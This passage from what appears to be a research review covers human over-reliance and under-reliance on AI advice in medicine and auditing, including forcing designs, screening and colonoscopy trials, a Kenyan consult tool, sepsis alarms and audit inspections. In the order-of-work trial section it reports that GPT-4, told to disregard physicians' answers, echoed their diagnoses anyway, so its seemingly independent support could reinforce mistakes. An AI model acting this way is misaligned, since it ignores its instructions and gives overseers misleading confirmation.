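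The Lahore trial probably avoided much of this problem because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. GPT-5.1 might give a low rating to an inserted error that it would not have made, but when the error is its own, it has to rate an answer it has already chosen. If the other two models share the mistake, the physician sees a wrong diagnosis with a reassuring light, which could be worse than no light. A trial that used ChatGPT's real errors would show how often this happens.

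Agreement between an AI's verdicts can persuade people even when it gives them no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had bought or evaluated used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications.

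When those two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

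Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. By the same reasoning, a hospital might show red lights but no green ones. But clinicians might then take the absence of a warning as approval.

A related remedy is to withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared how 259 clinicians performed without AI, with all of its predictions, and with a system that withheld potentially harmful ones. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition that was present. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing.

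### Designs that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think about the case. The idea predates its use with AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, giving as examples checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Training doctors to interrupt their own quick judgements has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which mental health professionals who received training made fewer errors in written cases of childhood bipolar disorder, and a study in which training did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

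Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements by their flavour and carbohydrate content.

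The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the results below combine them. The comparison group saw the advice and explanation immediately. In some cases a note also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

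| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance in choosing the ingredient from 64% to 48%. For the full decision, which included the replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

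Forcing also seems to have led people to reject some good advice. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the averages in the table imply that accuracy on the questions where it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, the same design would make people less accurate overall when the AI is wrong less than about 21% of the time, because the loss on correct advice would outweigh the 19-point gain on wrong advice.

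A 30-second wait is a small nuisance in an experiment with a couple of dozen questions, but it would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 scans. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose the design its staff liked best might therefore get less protection against wrong advice.

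Later results depend on the setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not much enjoy demanding thought. In another experiment it cites, people who saw only part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution. Making users do more of the work is therefore not always better than giving them something they can check.

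### Who goes first

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the model's advice keeps the advice from shaping their first impression and leaves a record of that impression. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in a trial of 70 US physicians (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, *npj Digital Medicine*).

The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones that Goh and colleagues had used. The researchers had given GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician. In one group, the physicians saw its analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers. The system could also show where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

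Physicians who saw the AI's output before answering scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's output. The 3-point difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient's care, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

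The AI alone had a median score of 89.5%, and the researchers inserted no errors, so an order of work that makes physicians follow the AI more will usually raise their scores. The trial therefore does not show which order protects physicians better from wrong advice. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the advice but fell in 12, which shows that advice can also do harm. Some of the rises may have come from having a second chance to think about the case.

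Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered before the AI, compared with 631 when the AI answered first, but this difference was not significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds, which was significant. At that rate, 20 cases would take about half an hour longer.

The physician's answer also influenced the AI, which was less expected. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI went second, but 3% of the time when it went first. This happened even though the model had instructions to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who had made a mistake could therefore receive what looked like independent support for it. Software could avoid this by giving the model only the vignette and withholding the physician's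 answer until the model had finished.

Answering before seeing an AI's advice does not prevent people from switching to wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw an AI's heatmaps and decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose almost as much when the AI was right (13.0 points) but fell twice as much when it was wrong (9.6 points).

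### Evidence within reach

The remedies so far show people when to check or make them pause, but do not make checking easier. Another approach is to show the evidence for an answer alongside it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people recruited online, who used an AI system to check factual claims. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build.

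For each of eight claims, people saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. One group saw no further explanation. A second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. People then chose to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

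| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between groups were not significant. People said they used the documents more often than any other source of information, and only three of the 208 never opened one. Earlier studies found that people clicked links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window, which probably made them much easier to use, though fact-checking may also have encouraged people to look at them.

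People seem to have read the explanations instead of some of the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Skipping a document saves time if the explanation describes it correctly, but if the explanation leaves out a crucial sentence, the reader is less likely to find that sentence.

Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Even with access to them, people accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts and declined more than a quarter of the right ones. Nobody had to do extra research after declining a verdict, but in an audit, declining one could mean hours of work.

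### Following more without choosing better

Several of these experiments changed how often people followed the AI without clearly improving their choice of when to follow it. For example, the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations, which raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Highlighting words in hotel reviews had a similar effect in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

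Explanations still made people more accurate overall, since 75% of the advice was right. But people would have done better by accepting all of it. Even the group that saw explanations and separate verdicts judged only 66.9% of the cars correctly. To beat the AI's accuracy, people would have had to be more than three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. They were 1.3 times as likely without explanations and 1.5 times as likely with them.

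Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why people follow wrong advice. They asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with AI advice. About half also saw SHAP values. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only 50% of the time. On average, each person switched from a right answer to wrong advice 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times.

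People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more negative switches. After the researchers controlled for both attitudes, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer negative switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that an explanation can help people judge advice but also make them too willing to defer to it.

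The experiment suggests a reason why explanations might increase over-reliance, but does not show that they did. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making negative switches was only 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people. The suggested reason is also uncertain, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but only measured how transparent, competent and responsible people thought the AI was. They asked after the task, so someone who had often followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify having done so.

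### What lay participants can and cannot show

The participants in the experiments on meals, used cars and factual claims were all lay people. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them and control how often the AI is wrong, which makes these experiments useful for studying general habits, such as treating agreement as proof. But the results are a poor guide to how many errors a professional would catch, because someone who does not know what a car should cost may be unable to recognise a bad reason for its price, however carefully they read it. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice.

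A remedy for over-reliance could help experts more than laypeople, because experts have more knowledge to use once the remedy makes them stop and think. It could also help them less, if they already check the model's advice. Experiments with laypeople cannot show which effect is larger. They also leave out legal responsibility, long shifts and the need to justify a decision to a patient or client.

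The two Lahore trials, the order-of-work trial and the experiment on withheld predictions used clinicians, so they avoid the first of these problems. None of the remedies in this section has comparable evidence from auditors. Asking auditors to record their own estimate before they see the system's might help, but they would usually have seen management's figure already, and that could influence their estimate just as a model's advice can.

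## Clinical and audit tools observed in use

In nearly all of these experiments, the clinicians and auditors knew that their mistakes could not hurt a patient or client. Studies of tools in everyday use involve real consequences, a real workload and a model that errs at its usual rate. But researchers often have no comparable group working without the tool, and they seldom know what each person would have decided alone.

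Randomised trials in working clinics provide a comparison group, but they still don't record what clinicians concluded before seeing the tool's output. Several such trials have now been run in medicine, but there appear to be none in auditing, so the evidence on audit tools comes from regulators' reviews, inspection results and statistics about whole firms.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI system sorted mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson,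 2026) reports the final results.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
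| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly met this criterion. This does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that, in the trial's earlier results, screen-reading work fell by 44% and cancer detection rose by 29%, with no increase in false positives.

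The rates imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity is therefore stronger evidence of improved detection than of benefit to the women screened.

This method saved work without requiring radiologists to judge the model's reasons. When the AI wrongly sent a mammogram to a single reader, the patient lost a second opinion, but a radiologist still examined the image. Agarwal and colleagues had suggested giving each X-ray either to a model or to an unaided radiologist, which would save more work but leave some images with no human reader. The trial does not show how much of the effect came from the sorting and how much from the AI's help in finding suspicious areas, or how often radiologists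 accepted a wrong suggestion. It does show that a hospital can test how radiologists and AI work together by measuring patients' outcomes, and that the arrangement can succeed even if nobody knows why the model gave a particular score.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can raise the rate by marking possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who regularly use such a system become worse at working without it.

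Researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in another trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did both sets. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

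The main difficulty is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

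Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with AI. This rate was higher than on days without AI but lower than before the AI was introduced, though the latter difference was not significant. Something may have lowered detection in all patients, such as a change in who was coming for an examination. The doctors may also have become less attentive on all days, with the AI making up for only part of the loss.

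The rate fell most where it had started highest, a pattern that often appears when an unusually good period ends by chance. For example, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen male doctors. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to matter) per examination barely changed.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other effects of time by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. The same argument makes a change in attention a more plausible explanation than a loss of ability, and they suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it.

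van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer another reading. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In a neighbouring letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on, as though they were waiting for its marks. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

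### Did the loss last?

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted how many of 5,013 colonoscopies found a polyp at least 5 mm across. (A polyp is any such growth, including adenomas.)

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
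|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain in skill. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

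The two studies also addressed different questions, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors no longer have the AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI and the doctors worked both with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors may have improved with practice in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The researchers matched 2,356 patients in each group, but those examined without AI had 31 invasive cancers and those examined with it had 16. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this difference to unmeasured differences between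 the patients, and says that studies of lost skill have varied too much to support a firm conclusion.

Concern about skill loss goes beyond this evidence. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The theory of technology dominance predicts such a loss over years of use, which cannot be tested with three months of data from Poland.

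There is better evidence that AI helps while it is in use. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for military veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen sites that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 other sites. Yet 40% of the doctors who answered a survey thought the AI had made no difference to their own detection rate, and half complained of too many false alarms. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is taken away. A hospital would miss this problem if it measured doctors' performance only while they were using the AI.

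### A consultation tool in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most of the patients. It built AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to read the officer's notes during a visit and raise an alert if it detects a possible error. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on a study of 39,849 visits, reports that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) calculates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. In a survey, every clinician with the tool said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial".

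A randomised trial then tested whether the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, benefited patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and analysed 9,347 of their patients from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not.

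Adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw figures because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more. Failures were rare in both groups, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

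The tool clearly improved the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and a complete record when the officer had used it. But the records showed no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The tool responds to what an officer writes, so it may change the notes more easily than the care. Studies that judge a tool by the quality of records could therefore overstate its value to patients.

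In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts, which warned officers of a probable error, and considered 91.8% of the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases.

The panel must have found at least 521 of the 805 responses that did not fully follow the advice (65%) unjustified, even if every officer who did follow it fully was wrong to do so. This looks like widespread under-reliance, though the officers had seen the patients and the panel had only the records. Some officers may have known something they did not write down, or lacked a test or drug that the tool recommended. Some may have been short of time, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes.

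The officers in Kenya responded in almost the opposite way to the physicians in Lahore, where inserted errors made diagnoses much worse. One likely reason is the form of the advice. The Lahore physicians received a recommendation they could adopt at once, while the officers in Kenya received an alert after they had started writing a plan and had to go back and change something to act on it.

### How often are clinicians right to disagree?

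Few studies of routine work record every case in which a clinician and a model disagreed and later add the correct answer, though hospitals could learn a great deal from such a record. The closest example comes from a university hospital in Budapest, where radiologists looking for fractures could choose to consult an AI system. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's output with the final reports for 1,143 cases from February 2024, using one specialist's later reading as the correct answer.

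The report and the AI disagreed in 144 cases. The study gives the number of fractures that each found and the other missed, and its overall totals imply the rest:

| Correct answer | Only the AI was right | Only the radiologist was right |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 57 | 37 |
| No fracture | 19 | 31 |
| Total | 76 | 68 |

The radiologists were therefore right in 47% of the disagreements. If they had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have found 20 more fractures and raised 12 more false alarms. That might be a good trade in an emergency department, where a missed fracture can do more harm than an unnecessary follow-up. But always adopting the AI's answer would also have replaced 68 correct judgements with wrong ones.

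These disagreements may not be overrides, because the study did not record whether the radiologists had looked at the AI's output. Many of the 57 missed fractures may have appeared in results that nobody opened. The radiologists found 89.1% of fractures in November, before they had access to the AI, and 89.9% in February, when they had it, which was not a significant change. On the same two sets of cases, the AI's rate rose from 87.8% to 93.5%. Since the study names only one version of the software, the February fractures may have been easier to see, in which case access to the AI helped even less than it seems.

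*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a study in which clinicians read stored images rather than treating patients. The study recorded their first diagnoses, which differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were then right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (31.7%). Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections and senior residents in 14 of 30, which leaves 8 of 48 for junior residents.

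In the earlier study of children's fractures, however, the radiologists' majority view was usually right when it differed from the AI's. Which side is right more often depends on how good the model and the readers are, and on how many readers look at each image. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the outcomes. A hospital where doctors override 5% of outputs may have an excellent model or very trusting doctors.

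### A sepsis alarm checked against outcomes

Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes can also reveal a fault when nobody can inspect the model itself. Hundreds of US hospitals used a proprietary model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

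Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's own documents. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, the group for whom an alarm is most needed.

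Explanations of individual alarms probably could not have revealed this fault, and none were needed to find it. A doctor might find each alarm reasonable, since patients who trigger one are often ill, and would receive no alarm for the patients the model missed. Measuring the rate of missed cases requires the outcomes of all patients, including those the tool did not flag. Epic revised the model the following year.

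Outcome data also have limits. They showed that the alarm performed badly at Michigan but not why, so a developer would still have to investigate the cause before fixing the alarm. They can also hide a fault when treatment affects the outcome, as with the pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them. Someone also has to evaluate the outcomes, and the alarm was already in wide use before these results appeared.

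### What audit firms check

UK audit firms check their tools mainly before release. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify automated tools as reliable and suitable for audits. The review covers ordinary data analysis as well as AI, and relies mostly on information from 2024.

All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. After release, they mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences. None formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. One firm reported usage against targets, which could reward teams for using a tool even where it did not help. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop measures of this effect on quality, and said the firms were already looking into it.

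Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in their certification templates. The others said they told users about these through training and guidance, which may work as well if users read the guidance. But firms typically gave formal training only for tools they expected auditors to use on many audits. Auditors using specialised tools were more likely to receive only written guidance, so they may have had less help recognising when a tool was unreliable.

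Most firms recertified a tool only when someone changed it, and relied on the tool's owner to notice that recertification was needed. One firm required recertification at least every three years. A check triggered only by software changes would miss a model that becomes less reliable for other reasons, for instance because clients start to do business in ways its training data did not cover.

The review does not show that the tools were bad, and the firms' practices may have improved since 2024. In that year the firms were planning to add checks for risks specific to AI and were using generative AI only for assistance such as chatbots. But a firm that does not measure how a tool affects its audits has no equivalent of the Swedish trial or the Michigan comparison. It might know that a tool calculates an unusual-entry score correctly but not whether auditors who receive the score find more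 misstatements.

### AI investment and restated accounts

Researchers outside the firms have used public records to look for an effect of AI on audits. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (*Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, 2022) used the résumés of more than 310,000 employees to estimate how many AI specialists each of the 36 largest US audit firms employed. They compared these estimates with restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement suggests that the auditor missed something.

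An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement, 0.9% lower fees and, after four years, 7.1% fewer accounting employees. In interviews, audit partners said their main aim in using AI was to improve quality.

This is some evidence that firms which invest in AI do better audits, but it does not show that auditors rely on the tools well. The résumés show whom a firm employed, not which audits used a model or what the auditors did with its output. Firms that hire AI specialists may also improve their training or choose less risky clients. Restatements are an imperfect measure because a company restates only the errors that somebody finds. If a tool led auditors to overlook a certain kind of fraud and nobody else noticed it, the audits would look as good as before. The data also predate the language models and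 agentic tools that firms are now introducing.

### The US inspection results of 2026

In August 2026, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors, reported a much smaller share of inspected audits in which the four largest firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions.

| Firm | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 28% | 5% |
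| KPMG | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 16% | 9% |
| Deloitte | 14% | 9% |

Jenkins (2026), in *AI*, quotes a statement from EY calling its improvement a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and talent, including wider use of AI and advanced analytics. But EY also standardised its audits, removed unnecessary steps, concentrated on the main risks and spent more on training and pay. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of deficiencies. The results do not reflect the generative and agentic tools EY introduced in 2026. Jenkins finds it hard to imagine that technology did not help the other three firms too, but offers no evidence about them.

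The inspections themselves may have changed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the four firms' combined rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023 and 20% in 2024. If that trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The post puts the actual rate at 8%, although the four published rates average 9%, and a drop to either figure is too large to be luck.

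The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The dates on the reports are also unusual, running from 21 May to 22 July 2026, whereas all four reports had the same date a year earlier. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings that its inspectors had proposed. It also notes that the PCAOB published a study of the previous year's smaller improvement but not of the latest one.

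The post's author concedes that this explanation is speculative, because the law keeps discussions between firms and inspectors confidential. EY's explanation is no easier to check. The figures don't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient, or which part of any improvement came from AI. The PCAOB could learn more about AI's effect by comparing audits that used a particular tool with similar audits that did not, all inspected to the same standard.

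Even in a fair inspection, inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered and recorded enough evidence. AI could improve the auditor's records without making the auditor more likely to notice a false figure, much as the tool in Kenya improved notes without clearly benefiting patients.

### Why no audit failure has been blamed on AI

No public case appears to trace a failed audit to an auditor's reliance on an AI tool. This is only weak reassurance, because a missed misstatement may never be discovered. If it is, investigators will ask why the auditor lacked sufficient evidence, and may blame poor judgement or inadequate testing even if the auditor had trusted a model's rating. The FRC found that firms may sometimes consider the use of tools when they analyse the causes of a problem, but these analyses usually begin only after somebody has noticed the problem.

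Michigan could test its sepsis alarm because it knew which patients had developed sepsis, including those the alarm missed. An audit firm has no list of the misstatements its tools have missed. It could make a small one by planting false entries in copies of old client records, running the tool and seeing which entries its audit teams catch. The FRC's review describes firms testing their tools in advance, but not testing their auditors in this way.

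## What clinicians and auditors say

Trials and hospital records can show what people did with a tool, but seldom why they did it. In interviews, clinicians and auditors can give their reasons and describe what they want from an explanation, how they would use it and what gets in the way at work. They are much less able to say whether explanations improve their decisions, because that requires knowing what they would have decided without them. In the four medical studies below, nobody was using the tool to treat a patient, so participants mostly described what they expected to do.

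### When clinicians want reasons

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a mock-up of a tool for predicting when treatment will stop controlling a patient's virus. The mock-up showed three example patients, with a LIME chart of the features behind each risk level. The model was not running, and the researchers told participants that the risk levels were only illustrations.

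One participant expected to open the explanation if the model's rating differed from their own, but probably not if the two agreed. This is one person's stated intention, but it is plausible because reading explanations takes time. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the clinician and the model independently made the same mistake in 8 cases. A clinician who read explanations only after a disagreement would not read them for those 8.

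Other participants wanted reasons so they could decide what to do next. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would deal with that first. LIME does not support this use, because it estimates a feature's effect on the model's output, which may differ from how much arranging transport would reduce the patient's risk.

The staff also asked questions that could expose a fault. Several asked whether the model considered housing, money and family support as well as laboratory results. One asked how old a record of drug use was, since an old entry could make a prediction wrong even if the explanation accurately described how the model reached it. On average, participants rated the mock-up 4.33 out of 5 for being easy to use and learn, but 3.83 for its explanations and how well it supported decisions.

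Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in intensive care in Australia, and showed them conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The conflict did not trouble them much as long as the prediction was accurate. Three participants pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same clinical decision, and one nurse would take an alarm seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". That is sensible when the alarm only prompts someone to examine the patient.

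But when an alarm sounds, a clinician doesn't know whether the prediction is accurate. The researchers deliberately used only correct predictions, so the interviews cannot show whether anyone would have treated conflicting explanations as a sign of a false alarm.

### Trust built by experience

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany to compare three explanations of one model prediction, the risk that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse. One was a SHAP bar chart, and another was a table of changes in laboratory values that would lower the predicted risk. The third was a rule by which two of the patient's values were enough to put the risk between 67% and 100%.

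Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, but five stressed that trust in such a system takes a long time to build and depends on continued use. Eleven of the 14 intensive-care staff also said their trust would depend on repeated use, consistent performance or seeing how patients fared.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, five psychologists from a Danish clinic's nine-member screening team tried a model that suggests which of four conditions to treat. They worked out what the display meant, considered the risks and then decided when they would rely on the model. Some would let it send clear cases straight to an interview, but one objected to letting it reject anyone. The psychologists also wanted the model to use what patients had written in their own words, which might mention suicidal thoughts that the questionnaire scores did not show.

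One psychologist came to trust the model more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both might be wrong. The researchers warn that early agreement could lead to confirmation bias. The psychologists had received no figures on the model's accuracy, so agreement was one of the few ways they could judge it.

Experience with a tool is a good basis for trust only if users discover its errors. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it makes no errors in a user's first 20 cases. When it does make an error, a user who made the same mistake will count its answer as correct until the outcome shows otherwise. Auditors, who may never learn the outcome, could use a tool for years without finding out how often it is wrong.

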